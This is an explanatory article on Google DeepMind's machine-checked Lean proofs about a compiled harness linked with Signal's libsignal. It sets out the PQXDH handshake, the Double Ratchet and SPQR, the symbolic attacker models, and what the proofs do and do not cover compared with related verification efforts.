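# Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code and Signal: what the proofs cover and what they leave out

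## Signal's protocol and what a formal proof can say about it

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind published computer-checked proofs that a program built from the messaging app Signal's encryption code has certain security properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the proofs and the team of AI agents that wrote them, and *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced the work the same day. The proofs cover how two people's devices agree on a first secret and how they then change keys while exchanging messages. The proofs apply to a small program linked with libsignal, Signal's open-source library, rather than to all of libsignal (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). They do not cover group chats, the Android and iOS apps or key generation, according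 to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*.

The Signal protocol is a published set of rules for end-to-end encryption, which lets only the devices at the two ends of a conversation read it, not the server in between. *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (Connell and Schmidt, 2025) dates the protocol's publication to 2013 and says it protects the conversations of billions of people, since WhatsApp and other messengers also adopted it. Signal maintains the protocol's reference implementation, libsignal.

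### From published keys to a first message

Much of the protocol relies on Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Each party holds a private key and gives out the matching public key. Alice combines her private key with Bob's public key, Bob combines his private key with Alice's public key, and both get the same number. Someone who has seen only the two public keys cannot feasibly compute this number, at least not without a large quantum computer. Signal uses an elliptic-curve version with public keys of only 32 bytes.

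Bob may be offline when Alice first writes to him, so he uploads several public keys to a server in advance. Under Signal's specification of the handshake, *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol* (Kret and Schmidt, 2023), these are a long-term identity key, a "signed prekey" that he replaces about once a week or once a month, a stock of one-time prekeys that are each good for a single handshake, and post-quantum prekeys. The post-quantum prekeys belong to a different kind of scheme, a key-encapsulation mechanism (KEM). Alice can use one to wrap a fresh random secret in a ciphertext that only Bob's private key can open, and no known quantum attack breaks the scheme. Bob signs the signed prekey and every post-quantum prekey with his identity key.

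Alice fetches a bundle of these keys and checks the signatures. If any check fails, she stops. Otherwise she generates a new key pair for this handshake only, her ephemeral key, and computes up to five secrets:

- DH1, from her identity key and Bob's signed prekey
- DH2, from her ephemeral key and Bob's identity key
- DH3, from her ephemeral key and Bob's signed prekey
- DH4, from her ephemeral key and Bob's one-time prekey, if the server had one left
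- SS, the secret she wraps for Bob's post-quantum prekey

She strings them together and feeds them to a key derivation function (KDF), a one-way function whose output looks random to anyone who does not know the input:

SK = KDF(DH1 ‖ DH2 ‖ DH3 ‖ DH4 ‖ SS)

An attacker needs every input to compute SK, and the inputs protect against different attackers. DH1 and DH2 tie the key to Alice's and Bob's identities. DH3 and DH4 use only keys that Alice and Bob soon delete, so someone who later steals their identity keys still cannot compute these two values. SS protects against an attacker who records traffic today to attack later with a quantum computer, which would reveal all four Diffie–Hellman values but not SS.

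Alice now deletes her ephemeral private key and the intermediate values. She sends Bob her identity key, her ephemeral public key, the wrapped secret, identifiers for the prekeys she used, and a first encrypted message. Bob repeats the calculation from his side. If the message decrypts, he deletes the private half of any one-time prekey she used. If not, he abandons the session.

Kret and Schmidt acknowledge that the post-quantum part of this handshake protects only secrecy. An attacker who already had a quantum computer during the handshake could work out Bob's private identity key from the public one, use it to sign their own post-quantum prekeys, and impersonate Bob. A smaller weakness is that when the handshake uses no one-time prekey, an attacker can resend Alice's first message and Bob will accept it again. Kret and Schmidt leave it to the next stage of the protocol to add fresh randomness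 from Bob.

### How the keys change

Signal uses SK only to derive other keys, by a method specified in *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025). For each message, the sender runs a "chain key" through a KDF, which outputs the next chain key and a key that encrypts only that message. The sender then deletes the old chain key. Because the KDF is one-way, someone who steals the current chain key can't use it to read earlier messages.

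But a thief who steals a chain key can also compute the later keys in that chain, so the Double Ratchet adds a second mechanism. Every message carries the sender's current Diffie–Hellman public key in its header. When Alice receives a new one from Bob, she computes a shared value with it, replaces her own key pair, computes another shared value, and mixes both into a "root key" from which new chains start. Bob does the same when her next message arrives. This keeps adding fresh secrets as long as the two keep replying to each other.

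These fresh secrets come from Diffie–Hellman, and a quantum computer would expose them. In October 2025 Signal announced the Sparse Post-Quantum Ratchet, or SPQR, which feeds in secrets from a KEM instead. In the KEM that Signal chose, a public key takes 1,184 bytes and the ciphertext sent in reply takes 1,088, compared with 32 for an elliptic-curve key. Signal did not want to attach that much data to every message, so SPQR cuts both into small pieces that travel with ordinary messages. It encodes the pieces so that any sufficiently large set of them rebuilds the whole. An attacker therefore cannot stall the exchange by dropping one particular piece; they would have to block nearly everything, and Alice and Bob would notice. The ratchet is called "sparse" because sending all this data takes many messages, so new shared secrets arrive less often.

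In simulations reported by Connell and Schmidt, designs that used the available bandwidth to generate these secrets faster generally left more messages vulnerable. A device that works ahead has to store private keys for secrets it has not used yet, and a single break-in then exposes all of them.

Signal runs the Double Ratchet and SPQR side by side and calls the combination the Triple Ratchet. Each protocol produces a key for every message, and a key derivation function (KDF) combines the two into the key that encrypts the message. An attacker must break both protocols to read it.

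### Four properties and what a thief gets

The protocol's guarantees are easiest to explain with an example in which someone steals something. In this example, Mallory records all the traffic between Alice and Bob. Alice sends message A1, Bob replies with B1, and Alice then sends A2 and A3.

*Confidentiality* means that only Alice and Bob can read the messages. If Mallory obtains only the key to A2, she can read only that message, because the protocol derives no other key from a message key. The corresponding property for the handshake is that no third party learns SK, which Chaudhuri and colleagues list separately as handshake secrecy.

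*Authentication* means that a message Bob accepts as Alice's came from Alice, unaltered. If Mallory steals Alice's private identity key, she can open new sessions in Alice's name. She still cannot read A1 from her recording, because she would also need the ephemeral key that Alice deleted. If Mallory steals the private half of Bob's signed prekey, she can compute DH1 for any sender, so she can pose to Bob as anyone until he deletes that key.

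All of this assumes that Alice and Bob have each other's real identity keys. Kret and Schmidt expect them to compare key fingerprints or scan a QR code, and say that without such a check, neither has any cryptographic guarantee of who they are talking to. Symbolic Software (2026) modelled the unchecked case in Verifpal, a tool for analysing protocol designs. When an attacker could swap both identity keys in transit, all six properties tested failed, including confidentiality and authentication.

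*Forward secrecy* means that past messages stay secret when current keys leak. Suppose Mallory copies the entire state of the session from Alice's phone just after Alice sends A3. The keys to A1, B1, A2 and A3 are gone from the phone, and nothing left on it allows Mallory to recompute them. Her recordings of those four messages remain unreadable. (If Alice keeps her chat history on the phone, of course, Mallory can simply read it there. Forward secrecy is about recorded ciphertext.)

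There are exceptions. When messages arrive out of order, the recipient's device stores the keys for the missing ones, and a thief gets those too. And if the server had run out of Bob's one-time prekeys when Alice first wrote to him, a thief who later steals his identity key and the two longer-lived prekeys can compute SK and read Alice's opening messages. Bob should therefore replace those prekeys often and delete the old ones.

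*Post-compromise security* protects future messages by making the conversation secure again after a temporary theft. With her copy of Alice's state, Mallory can run the sending chain forwards and read A4. She can also read Bob's next reply, B2, because Bob computes its key from a public key whose private half she has stolen. But when Alice receives B2, she generates a new ratchet key pair, which Mallory's copy does not contain. Mallory therefore cannot read Alice's next message, A5, or anything Bob writes after receiving A5.

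The conversation recovers only if Mallory does nothing but listen. Perrin and colleagues point out that an attacker who keeps intercepting messages and substituting her own ratchet keys can keep her access to the session, and that an attacker who has tampered with the phone's random number generator can predict the new keys. DeepMind's result has a similar condition. According to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* (2026), the conversation recovers if the attacker does not actively interfere at the next key update.

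If Mallory had a quantum computer, she could compute the new Diffie–Hellman values from the public keys in the headers, and the Double Ratchet alone would never shut her out. SPQR is meant to shut her out, but more slowly. According to Perrin and colleagues, the session recovers after two of SPQR's fresh secrets have gone into the ratchet.

### What a machine-checked proof consists of

Programmers mostly gain confidence in code by running it on examples. Formal verification replaces the examples with a proof that covers every case. It needs a program and a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do, and the theorem to prove is that the program meets the specification. A very simple one for an encryption routine might be:

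for every key k and every message m, decrypt(k, encrypt(k, m)) = m

A proof can cover every key and message, which no test could do. But this theorem guarantees only that decryption recovers the original message, not that the message stays secret. A routine that "encrypted" each message by leaving it unchanged would satisfy the theorem. To state secrecy, a specification has to describe what an attacker can see, send and steal, when she can steal it, and what she must still be unable to learn. The attacker in DeepMind's specifications controls the network and the servers and may steal long-term keys or the whole state of one party. A proof can be valid even if the statement it proves is badly chosen, so the choice of statement matters a great deal.

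DeepMind's agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that can also be used to state and prove theorems. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules and accepts or rejects the proof. The result doesn't depend on whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, or on how clumsy it is.

When Bruce Schneier, the security writer, posted the news in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), a reader named Clive Robinson asked who was ever going to read six million lines of Lean. Nobody needs to read them to know that the theorems follow, because the kernel checks the proofs. Chaudhuri and colleagues count about 6.5 million lines of proof, which they leave to the kernel, and about 26,000 lines that a person has to trust. Those 26,000 lines contain the specifications and a description of what the processor's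 instructions do. AI models helped draft the specifications, and human experts reviewed each one. Robinson's question still applies to these lines, since the kernel can't check whether a definition captures what Signal's users would want it to.

### Proofs about a design and proofs about code

Cryptographers had proved properties of Signal's protocol long before November 2026. Kret and Schmidt cite a formal analysis of the older handshake together with the Double Ratchet, and one of PQXDH by Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Charlie Jacomme and Franziskus Kiefer. The PQXDH analysis describes a weakness that arises with some KEMs. An attacker who has stolen one of Bob's post-quantum prekeys can take the secret that Alice wrapped for it and wrap it again for another of his prekeys, so one stolen key compromises sessions that should have been independent. The KEM that Signal uses prevents this, and the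 specification explains how to prevent it with a different KEM.

A formal analysis of a protocol works on a model, a compact mathematical description of who sends what to whom. It can find mistakes in the protocol's rules, but not in the program that is supposed to follow them. Said and Morio (2026) state in *From Specs to Apps* that guarantees proved for a model do not carry over to an implementation, which may leave out a step, use a different cryptographic function or contain a bug.

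Alice's program is supposed to check the signatures on Bob's prekeys, but a programmer could call the checking function and forget to act on its result. Ordinary tests would still pass, because honest servers deliver properly signed keys and messages decrypt as usual. A malicious server, however, could give Alice prekeys of its own making under Bob's name. Whoever runs that server would hold the private halves and could compute DH1, DH3, DH4 and SS, but not DH2, which depends on Bob's real identity key. Bob could not decrypt what Alice sends, but the attacker could keep a copy. If they stole Bob's private identity key a year later, they could compute DH2, then SK, and read it. Kret and Schmidt describe this attack to explain why the design includes signatures. The design would still be sound and every proof about it would still hold, but users of the faulty program would have lost part of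 their forward secrecy.

Such bugs do occur in real code. In a separate post, Symbolic Software (2026) reported that forward secrecy was broken in hpke-rs and that the library reused a value that must never repeat. hpke-rs implements a published encryption standard, and a component of Signal's code depends on it. Symbolic Software was openly quarreling with the library's maintainers at the time, so its tone needs discounting, though it says they adopted its fixes unchanged.

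One way to narrow the gap is to monitor a program as it runs. Said and Morio's team recorded the cryptographic operations and network traffic of Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web and used a monitor to compare them, step by step, with a formal model. The method takes weeks rather than years and works even where the source code is secret. However, it checks only the observed runs, so it misses bugs on paths those runs didn't take.

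A proof about the code itself covers every run that its assumptions allow. Some work of this kind had already been done on Signal. Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, reports that the firm Cryspen contributed to the formal analysis of SPQR's implementation as well as its design. Chaudhuri and colleagues claim specifically to be the first to connect protocol-level guarantees, such as forward secrecy, to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

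Libsignal's "code" can mean the source that programmers write in the language Rust or the processor instructions that a compiler produces from it. DeepMind's theorems are about the compiled instructions. A proof about the Rust source would not rule out errors introduced by the compiler.

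## The compiled program that was verified

Libsignal is a library, a collection of routines for other programs to call, so proving something about its machine instructions first requires a program that calls it. DeepMind's team used a harness, a small command-line program linked with libsignal. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists libsignal version 0.105.4 and the separate spqr library, which holds the code for the Sparse Post-Quantum Ratchet. The team compiled them with the standard Rust compiler for Linux on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that nearly all current phones use. The compiler produced a binary, a file of instructions that the processor executes directly, and DeepMind's machine-code theorems are about this one file.

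### What the harness reaches

According to EconoTimes, the harness sets up a session between two parties and lets them exchange messages. libsignal's Rust interface handles most of this with three functions. `process_prekey_bundle` takes the bundle of Bob's keys that Alice has fetched, checks the signatures and computes SK. `message_encrypt` moves the ratchet forward and encrypts a message, calling spqr for the post-quantum share of the key. `message_decrypt` does the reverse, and also completes Bob's side of the handshake when a first message arrives. A program can't set up a session and exchange messages without going through these functions or the code beneath them, so the proofs concern this part of libsignal.

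None of the three functions saves anything permanently. libsignal leaves storage to the calling program, which passes in the current session state and stores the new state afterwards. The Android and iOS apps each have their own storage code, and the harness needs its own too. This matters for forward secrecy because if an app kept an old copy of the session state on disk, a thief could find keys there that libsignal had discarded. A proof about the harness cannot rule that out for an app.

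Much of libsignal is unrelated to one-to-one sessions, including its code for group chats, hiding a sender's identity from the server, usernames, encrypted backups and connecting to Signal's servers. A harness of this kind doesn't need to call any of that code, and a linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into one file, ordinarily leaves out code that nothing calls. Although the handshake and the ratchet both depend on new keys, the paper excludes key generation, so DeepMind's proofs cover code that uses keys but not the code that generates them. The WIRED passage that Schneier quoted likewise refers to "the portions of the Signal protocol" that DeepMind looked at.

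### From Rust source to a security theorem

Several stages lie between the source code and a statement such as "past messages stay secret". One line of code, the signature check on Bob's prekeys, is enough to illustrate them. In the Rust source, this line returns an error if the signature is invalid and otherwise lets the program continue.

The compiler turns this rule into processor instructions. One instruction might call the routine that checks signatures, which leaves its answer in a register, one of the processor's small storage slots, as 0 for invalid or 1 for valid. The next might be:

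`cbz w0, fail`

This means "if register w0 holds zero, jump to the instruction labelled fail". In the binary, the instruction is four bytes long, and the variable names and types from the Rust source are gone.

To prove anything about those bytes, one needs a mathematical description of what they do, called a machine-code semantics. It represents the state of the machine as the contents of its registers and memory, together with a program counter, pc, which holds the address of the current instruction. For each instruction it defines how the state changes. For the jump above, the definition is:

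if w0 = 0, then pc becomes the address of fail; otherwise pc becomes pc + 4

Applying such definitions one after another gives the behaviour of the whole program. *LNSym*, an earlier Arm machine-code simulator written in Lean, works the same way, and its developers supply conformance tests that run only on a real AArch64 machine. DeepMind's description of the instruction set is about 8,000 lines long, according to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena*, and every machine-code theorem depends on those lines being right.

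With a semantics in place, a prover can establish a binary-level guarantee, a statement about what the program does on every input. For the signature check, the guarantee might be that, whatever bundle the server sends, the binary computes SK only if the signature routine returned 1. The proof has to cover bundles that no honest server would send. It also has to show that no other instruction overwrote the result before the jump tested it. Someone writing ordinary Rust rarely worries about this kind of overwriting, because the language stops a write to one variable from changing another. Machine code offers no such protection, so the prover must rule out overwriting again for each stretch of instructions. That probably accounts for a good part of the 6.5 million lines.

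DeepMind's proofs do not cover the instructions inside the cryptographic functions. Where the binary calls the signature routine or a cipher, the proofs use a specification of what that function should return.

A guarantee about one program on one device is still some way from a guarantee about a conversation, which involves two devices, a network and an attacker. In outline, proofs of this type join two results:

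1. Whatever the stored state, and whatever arrives from the network, the binary does only what the protocol's specification allows.
2. If both parties do only what the specification allows, no attacker of the stated kind can break the property, for example forward secrecy.

So no such attacker can break the property when both parties run the binary. Cryptographers already had results of the second kind for Signal's design. A missing signature check would falsify only the first result. DeepMind's machine-code theorems also assume that each party uses a single device.

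### What depends on the compiler

DeepMind verified the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler for the build it checked. If the proof covered only the Rust source, users would have to rely on the compiler to preserve the program's meaning. The Rust compiler is a very large program that rearranges, merges and deletes code to make it faster, and compilers of that size have bugs. If such a bug removed the jump to fail, the source-level theorem would still be true, but the binary would accept forged prekeys. The binary-level guarantee would then be false, and an attempt to prove it would not succeed. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, by Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, gives the same reason for low-level verification in cryptography generally: it minimises how much one has to trust.

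A compiler can weaken security even if it has no bugs. When a program overwrites an old key with zeros and never reads that memory again, the compiler may delete the overwrite because it does not affect the program's results. Programmers know how to prevent this, but a proof about the source code would not reveal that they had failed to do so. A proof about the binary would reveal it only if the specification required the memory to be cleared. DeepMind's theorems do not require this, since they leave other secrets in memory out of scope.

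The compiler still matters for identifying the file. The theorems are about specific bytes, and whether those bytes are libsignal 0.105.4 depends on how the team built them. An outsider could check this by compiling the same source with the same compiler and settings and comparing the two files.

For the same reason, the theorems don't automatically extend to any other file. When Signal's developers change a line of libsignal, the instructions change and addresses shift elsewhere in the binary. The developers release new versions often. Said and Morio cited libsignal 0.88.1 in September 2026, and DeepMind's proofs two months later were for 0.105.4. A newer compiler or a different optimisation setting also produces different instructions from the same source code.

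A different processor also needs a different semantics. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptographic library, implements each algorithm in assembly, the human-readable form of machine code, for each of six instruction sets. It includes Lean models of the instruction sets and proofs that each version of each algorithm is correct under the model for its own processor. A proof for the ARM64 version doesn't directly establish anything about the version for x86-64, which most Windows PCs use.

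iPhones and Android phones also run AArch64 instructions, but the compiled files inside their apps are not the harness, so the proofs don't cover them. The researchers expect their results to carry over to the apps if these run the protocol code unchanged. That seems fair, but anyone relying on it must trust that the compiler translated the same source correctly a second time, for a different program.

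Proving a new build might take less work than proving the first one. The protocol-level result does not involve instructions, so it could stay as it is while the agents redo the binary-level part. The original work took five people four weeks, and Google told WIRED that the approach needs a great deal of computing power. Signal already reruns some source-level proofs automatically. Connell and Schmidt's 2025 announcement of SPQR described checks that repeat the proofs about its Rust code each time a developer changes the code.

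### Proofs from the Rust source

Much current work on verified Rust assumes that the compiler is correct, so its proofs are not tied to one build. A common tool is Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into Lean. Rust allows only one part of a program to modify a piece of memory at a time, which lets Aeneas leave memory out of the translation. For example, a Rust function that adds one to a number stored in memory becomes a Lean function that takes a number and returns the next one, or reports an overflow. The proof then doesn't have to show that instructions do not overwrite each other's data. A theorem about the Lean version holds for the Rust code on every processor, provided that both Aeneas and the compiler translate correctly.

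*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the average cost of such proofs at a few dollars per line of Rust when AI models write them, though the cost varies widely between algorithms and models. More than half of the proof text is in proofs of under 100 lines, and only 14 proofs are longer than 500 lines. The team verified cryptographic algorithms, including ML-KEM, the key-encapsulation mechanism that SPQR uses, and then combined several of them into HPKE, the encryption standard that hpke-rs implements. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes similar work on the company's own cryptographic library and notes that shipped code rarely resembles the clean algorithm in a standard.

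These results cover the components that DeepMind's theorems take as given. They show that an implementation of ML-KEM computes what the standard prescribes, but not that a messaging program uses ML-KEM in the right place or deletes its keys on time. DeepMind's proofs are about the messaging program. The two sets of results can be combined directly only if both concern the same implementation of the component.

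A source-level project for Signal itself, called Signal Shot, is also under way. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, calls it a "public moonshot". The plan is to translate Signal's Rust code with Aeneas and prove it correct in Lean. Slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation, which funds the project, start with abstract models of the protocol and its attackers, covering PQXDH, the Double Ratchet and SPQR. The verification company Runtime Verification writes in *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* that it plans to take part. If Signal Shot succeeds, its theorems will apply to Signal's source code on any processor for which the compiler works correctly, whereas DeepMind's apply to one build and don't depend on the compiler being correct.

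### Whether the library code was unmodified

Chaudhuri and colleagues stress that they worked on unmodified code, which other methods do not always allow. Aeneas handles only some constructs in safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler enforces the memory rules. Programmers must rewrite any other code or verify it with another tool. Some earlier projects wrote entirely new programs. The researchers behind miTLS, an implementation of the protocol that secures web traffic, designed their code for proof from the start, and the later Project Everest developed verified code in F*, a proof-oriented language.

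Source-level verification can also leave executable code unchanged. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that verified two existing Rust libraries by adding only specifications and proofs to the source. But cryptographic libraries often contain both a portable version of a routine and faster ones that use SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once. CryptoProver's verification covers only the portable code, so a user whose computer selects a faster version runs unverified code.

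A binary-level proof avoids both difficulties. The agents work on the compiler's output, so they don't need annotations in the source or a particular style of Rust. It is also clear which version of a routine the theorem describes, because the compiler has already chosen one and put it in the file. DeepMind's team used a numbered release of libsignal and the standard compiler, so "unmodified" looks accurate for the library code.

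The word does not apply to the whole program. The harness around the library is new, and nobody uses it to communicate. Kohli and Chaudhuri summarise the result as verification of "the core cryptographic protections in Signal down to machine instructions", which a reader could easily take to mean the app on their phone. The cryptographic functions in the binary are also unmodified, but they have no proofs of their own.

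### Whether these proofs were the first

DeepMind has claimed to be first in two senses, one broad and one narrow. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports the broad claim from the company's announcement, which is that nobody had formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed cryptographic protocol before, by any method. Taken literally, this is hard to defend, because TLS is one of the most widely deployed protocols and the miTLS team published security proofs for their implementation of it years earlier. The claim makes sense only if "the implementation" means the one that people use.

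Chaudhuri and colleagues limit the claim to protocol-level guarantees for unmodified, widely used code. This excludes miTLS, which few people ever ran. It also excludes Cryspen's work on spqr, to the extent that the work showed the code was correct but did not use that result to prove a whole conversation secure.

The nearest rival is CryptoBap, the subject of a doctoral thesis at Saarland University by Nasrabadi (2025). CryptoBap verifies security properties directly on the machine code of protocol implementations, for ARMv8 (which introduced AArch64) and for RISC-V, a different instruction set. It translates the binary into a simpler intermediate language, then executes the program symbolically, with placeholders for keys and messages, and records what the program does along each path. Calls to cryptographic functions become abstract operations. The result is a model of the protocol derived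 from the binary, so a signature check missing from the binary would also be missing from the model. CryptoBap passes the model to existing protocol verifiers, which look for attacks or prove that there are none.

The idea of proving protocol security from a binary predates DeepMind's work. CryptoBap's case studies include WireGuard, a widely used VPN protocol that has been part of Linux since 2020. Nasrabadi's thesis also addresses side channels in the processor's inner workings, which DeepMind leaves out.

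The published CryptoBap analyses establish secrecy and authentication, while DeepMind's theorems also cover recovery after keys are stolen, in a protocol whose state keeps changing for as long as two people write to each other. A CryptoBap result depends on the translator, the symbolic execution and the external verifiers all working together correctly. In DeepMind's development, Lean's kernel checks the argument from the instructions to the security property, although people still have to trust the definitions. Chaudhuri and colleagues can fairly claim the first proof of that depth, checked by a single kernel, for a messaging protocol in everyday use. But the wording in their abstract is too broad if a machine-assisted analysis of WireGuard's binary counts as connecting protocol-level guarantees to widely used code.

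## The theorems that treat the cryptography as perfect

A proof that a program follows Signal's specification shows little about security without a description of the attacker. Chaudhuri and colleagues have two sets of proofs, which make different assumptions about what the attacker can do. In the symbolic proofs, she cannot break a cipher, a hash function or a key exchange, however long she tries. In the computational proofs, she has a small chance of breaking them, which the theorems bound. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* counts ten theorems in total but does not give the number of each kind.

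### What the attacker can derive

In a symbolic model every message is a term, an expression built from names and function symbols. If k is a key and m a message, enc(k, m) is the term for m encrypted with k. The term has no bits or length for a codebreaker to analyse. Cryptographers also call this kind of model the Dolev–Yao model, after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who introduced it in the early 1980s. Positive Intentions' *ProVerif Verification*, the documentation for a separate implementation of the Signal protocol, describes the usual attacker, who can intercept, alter and send messages on the network but can get around the cryptography only through a flaw in the protocol.

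So Mallory sees everything Alice and Bob send and decides what arrives. She can also make new terms out of the ones she has, but only by fixed rules. Four rules are enough for a toy version of Signal's message encryption:

- From k and m, she can make enc(k, m).
- From k and enc(k, m), she can get m.
- From a chain key c, she can compute next(c), the chain key that follows it.
- From a chain key c, she can compute msg(c), the key that encrypts one message.

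The model represents a key derivation function as one-way by having no rule that recovers c from next(c) or msg(c). It also has no rule for opening enc(k, m) without k.

Suppose Alice starts with the chain key c1 and sends three messages, A1, A2 and A3. Her second chain key, c2, is next(c1), and her third, c3, is next(c2). Mallory records three terms:

enc(msg(c1), A1), enc(msg(c2), A2), enc(msg(c3), A3)

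She can't derive any of the messages from these alone. She can hold a ciphertext back, deliver it twice or encrypt it again with a key of her own, but none of this helps her learn what it contains.

Suppose Mallory steals c2 from Alice's phone after Alice has sent A1 and deleted c1. Mallory can compute msg(c2) and read A2. She can also compute next(c2), which is c3, then use c3 to compute msg(c3) and read A3. A1 stays secret, a simple case of forward secrecy, because reading it requires msg(c1), and none of the rules produces msg(c1) from anything she holds.

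Diffie–Hellman key exchange needs an equation as well as rules. If pub(a) is the public key that belongs to the private key a, the equation is:

dh(a, pub(b)) = dh(b, pub(a))

Alice computes the left side and Bob computes the right, and both get the same term. Mallory has pub(a) and pub(b), but she can't compute either side without a or b.

### Proving that she never succeeds

Inspecting the rules and finding no attack is not quite enough, because Mallory can apply them forever, encrypting a term, encrypting the result and so on, and nobody can list everything she might derive. The usual method of proof is to consider the first moment at which something goes wrong.

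Suppose Mallory obtains c1, msg(c1) or A1, and consider whichever she obtains first. A1 cannot be first, because Alice sent it only inside enc(msg(c1), A1), which Mallory could open only if she already had msg(c1). The key msg(c1) cannot be first, because Alice never sent it as the content of a message, so Mallory would have had to compute it from c1. Nor can c1 be first, because no rule builds it, and it occurs in her recording only inside next and msg, from which no rule can extract it. Mallory therefore never obtains any of the three.

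This argument works for any number of messages, even a chain of three million, and Lean can check every step.

Most symbolic analyses of protocols rely on automatic search instead. ProVerif, the tool that Positive Intentions uses, explores the possible executions of a protocol and checks whether the property holds in all of them. Verifpal replaces values in the protocol with others that the attacker knows. According to Symbolic Software, the number of combinations grows very quickly with the size of the model, and for a long time this kept Verifpal from finishing its analysis of Signal. A proof written in a proof assistant such as Lean may not need this kind of search, but somebody has to find the argument. For a protocol the size of Signal's, with two interlocking ratchets and messages that can arrive in any order, the argument is far longer than the one above, and DeepMind used agents to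 write it.

### Which keys she may steal

A secrecy theorem would be false if it allowed Mallory to steal anything at any time, since she could take the key she wanted. Every secrecy theorem therefore specifies which thefts are allowed, and its strength depends largely on which ones. In DeepMind's specifications, she may take long-term keys or the whole state of one party.

In the handshake, the formula for SK determines which key thefts matter. Mallory needs all five inputs to compute SK, and she can compute any Diffie–Hellman value among them if she has either of the two private keys behind it. The table covers the case where she recorded the handshake without interfering, and Alice and Bob have since deleted the keys the protocol tells them to delete.

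| What Mallory obtains later | What she can compute | What she still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Both identity keys | DH1, DH2 | DH3, DH4, SS |
| Both identity keys and Bob's signed prekey | DH1, DH2, DH3 | DH4, SS |
| Bob's identity key, signed prekey and post-quantum prekey | DH1, DH2, DH3, SS | DH4, or nothing if the handshake used no one-time prekey |
| A quantum computer | DH1, DH2, DH3, DH4 | SS |
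| A quantum computer and Bob's post-quantum prekey | All five | Nothing |

The symbolic result that EconoTimes describes, handshake secrecy against a future quantum attacker, belongs in the fourth row. Neither press account spells out the content of any other symbolic theorem. EconoTimes puts the results about messages (confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security) among the computational proofs. It also reports that two old bugs, restored as a test, each violated a symbolic theorem, so the symbolic theorems rule out at least some real mistakes.

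The properties of messages also have symbolic forms, which depend heavily on the order of events. In the toy example, a forward secrecy theorem would say that if Mallory steals a chain key only after Alice has sent A1, Bob has received it, and both have deleted c1, she never derives A1. The theorem must include Bob's receipt because he keeps his copy of c1 until A1 reaches him. If Mallory delays A1 on the network and breaks into Bob's phone in the meantime, she can read the message.

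A post-compromise security theorem covers messages sent after an attacker steals secrets. It needs a condition on what happens between the theft and the message, such as DeepMind's requirement that the attacker not interfere at the next key update.

Theorems with "authentication" in their names can prove different things about how Bob accepting a message relates to Alice sending it. The weaker form requires that whenever Bob accepts m as Alice's, Alice sent m to Bob at some point. The stronger form requires a separate sending for every acceptance, which rules out replays. In a handshake without a one-time prekey, Alice's first message can be replayed. The weaker form still holds there because Alice did send the message once, but the stronger form is false unless Bob's program does something extra to recognise a repeat.

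### The attacker with a future quantum computer

SS protects against the quantum attacker in EconoTimes's account, who records the handshake today and gets a quantum computer years later. Security researchers often call this attack "harvest now, decrypt later".

One additional rule is enough to represent her in a symbolic model:

- From pub(a), she can compute a.

Mallory can use this rule only after the handshake is over. A thief who breaks into a phone finds only the keys still stored there, so Alice and Bob can protect themselves by deleting keys early. Deletion doesn't help against this rule, because it lets Mallory compute a private key from its public half. Even if Alice deleted her ephemeral private key years ago, Mallory can recover it from the public key in her recording. She can do the same with Bob's one-time prekey, and so can compute every Diffie–Hellman value in the handshake.

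Mallory can't derive SS, because the model has no rule that leads from Bob's post-quantum prekey, or from the secret Alice wrapped for it, to the private key that unwraps the secret. Mallory therefore has only four of the five inputs and can't derive SK.

Deleting keys still matters for this one component, the post-quantum prekey. If Bob's prekey was meant for a single handshake, he deletes the private half afterwards, and a quantum computer cannot recover it. But if the server had run out of single-use prekeys and gave Alice a longer-lived one, the private half stays on Bob's phone until he replaces it. Anyone who steals it before then and later acquires a quantum computer can recover the session key, as in the last row of the table. Bob's deleted one-time elliptic-curve prekey would still have protected the session against an attacker without a quantum computer.

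The word "future" also excludes an attacker who has a quantum computer during the handshake and can impersonate Bob. That weakness is in the design, so no proof could remove it.

According to EconoTimes, the quantum result covers only the handshake, and the analyses of the handshake together with the Triple Ratchet address classical attackers (those without quantum computers). Neither press account mentions a theorem that extends the quantum result to the ratchet.

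How much this leaves open depends on whether anyone steals anything. If nobody does, the secrecy of SK does much to protect the root keys. The first root key comes from SK, and each later one comes from the previous root key and a fresh secret. If Mallory can compute every fresh Diffie–Hellman secret but has never had a root key, she still lacks an input at every step. The reasoning is the same as for the chain keys, but turning this sketch into a theorem would take work.

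Past messages should also be safe if Mallory steals Alice's state and has a quantum computer. The state no longer contains the old root and chain keys, and Mallory's extra rule lets her recover private keys from public keys but not run a key derivation function backwards.

Recovery after a theft, however, depends entirely on SPQR, the post-quantum ratchet, if the thief has a quantum computer. The reported theorems don't cover that kind of thief.

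The binary includes SPQR's code, and the computational theorems cover it as part of the Triple Ratchet. But a classical attacker is a poor test of SPQR, because the older Double Ratchet already protects against one. A theorem about such an attacker can show that adding SPQR did no harm, for example that the code combining the two keys doesn't compromise either of them, but it could hold even if SPQR added no protection. Assurance that Signal conversations recover from theft by a quantum attacker has to come from elsewhere, such as the earlier formal analysis of SPQR to which Cryspen contributed.

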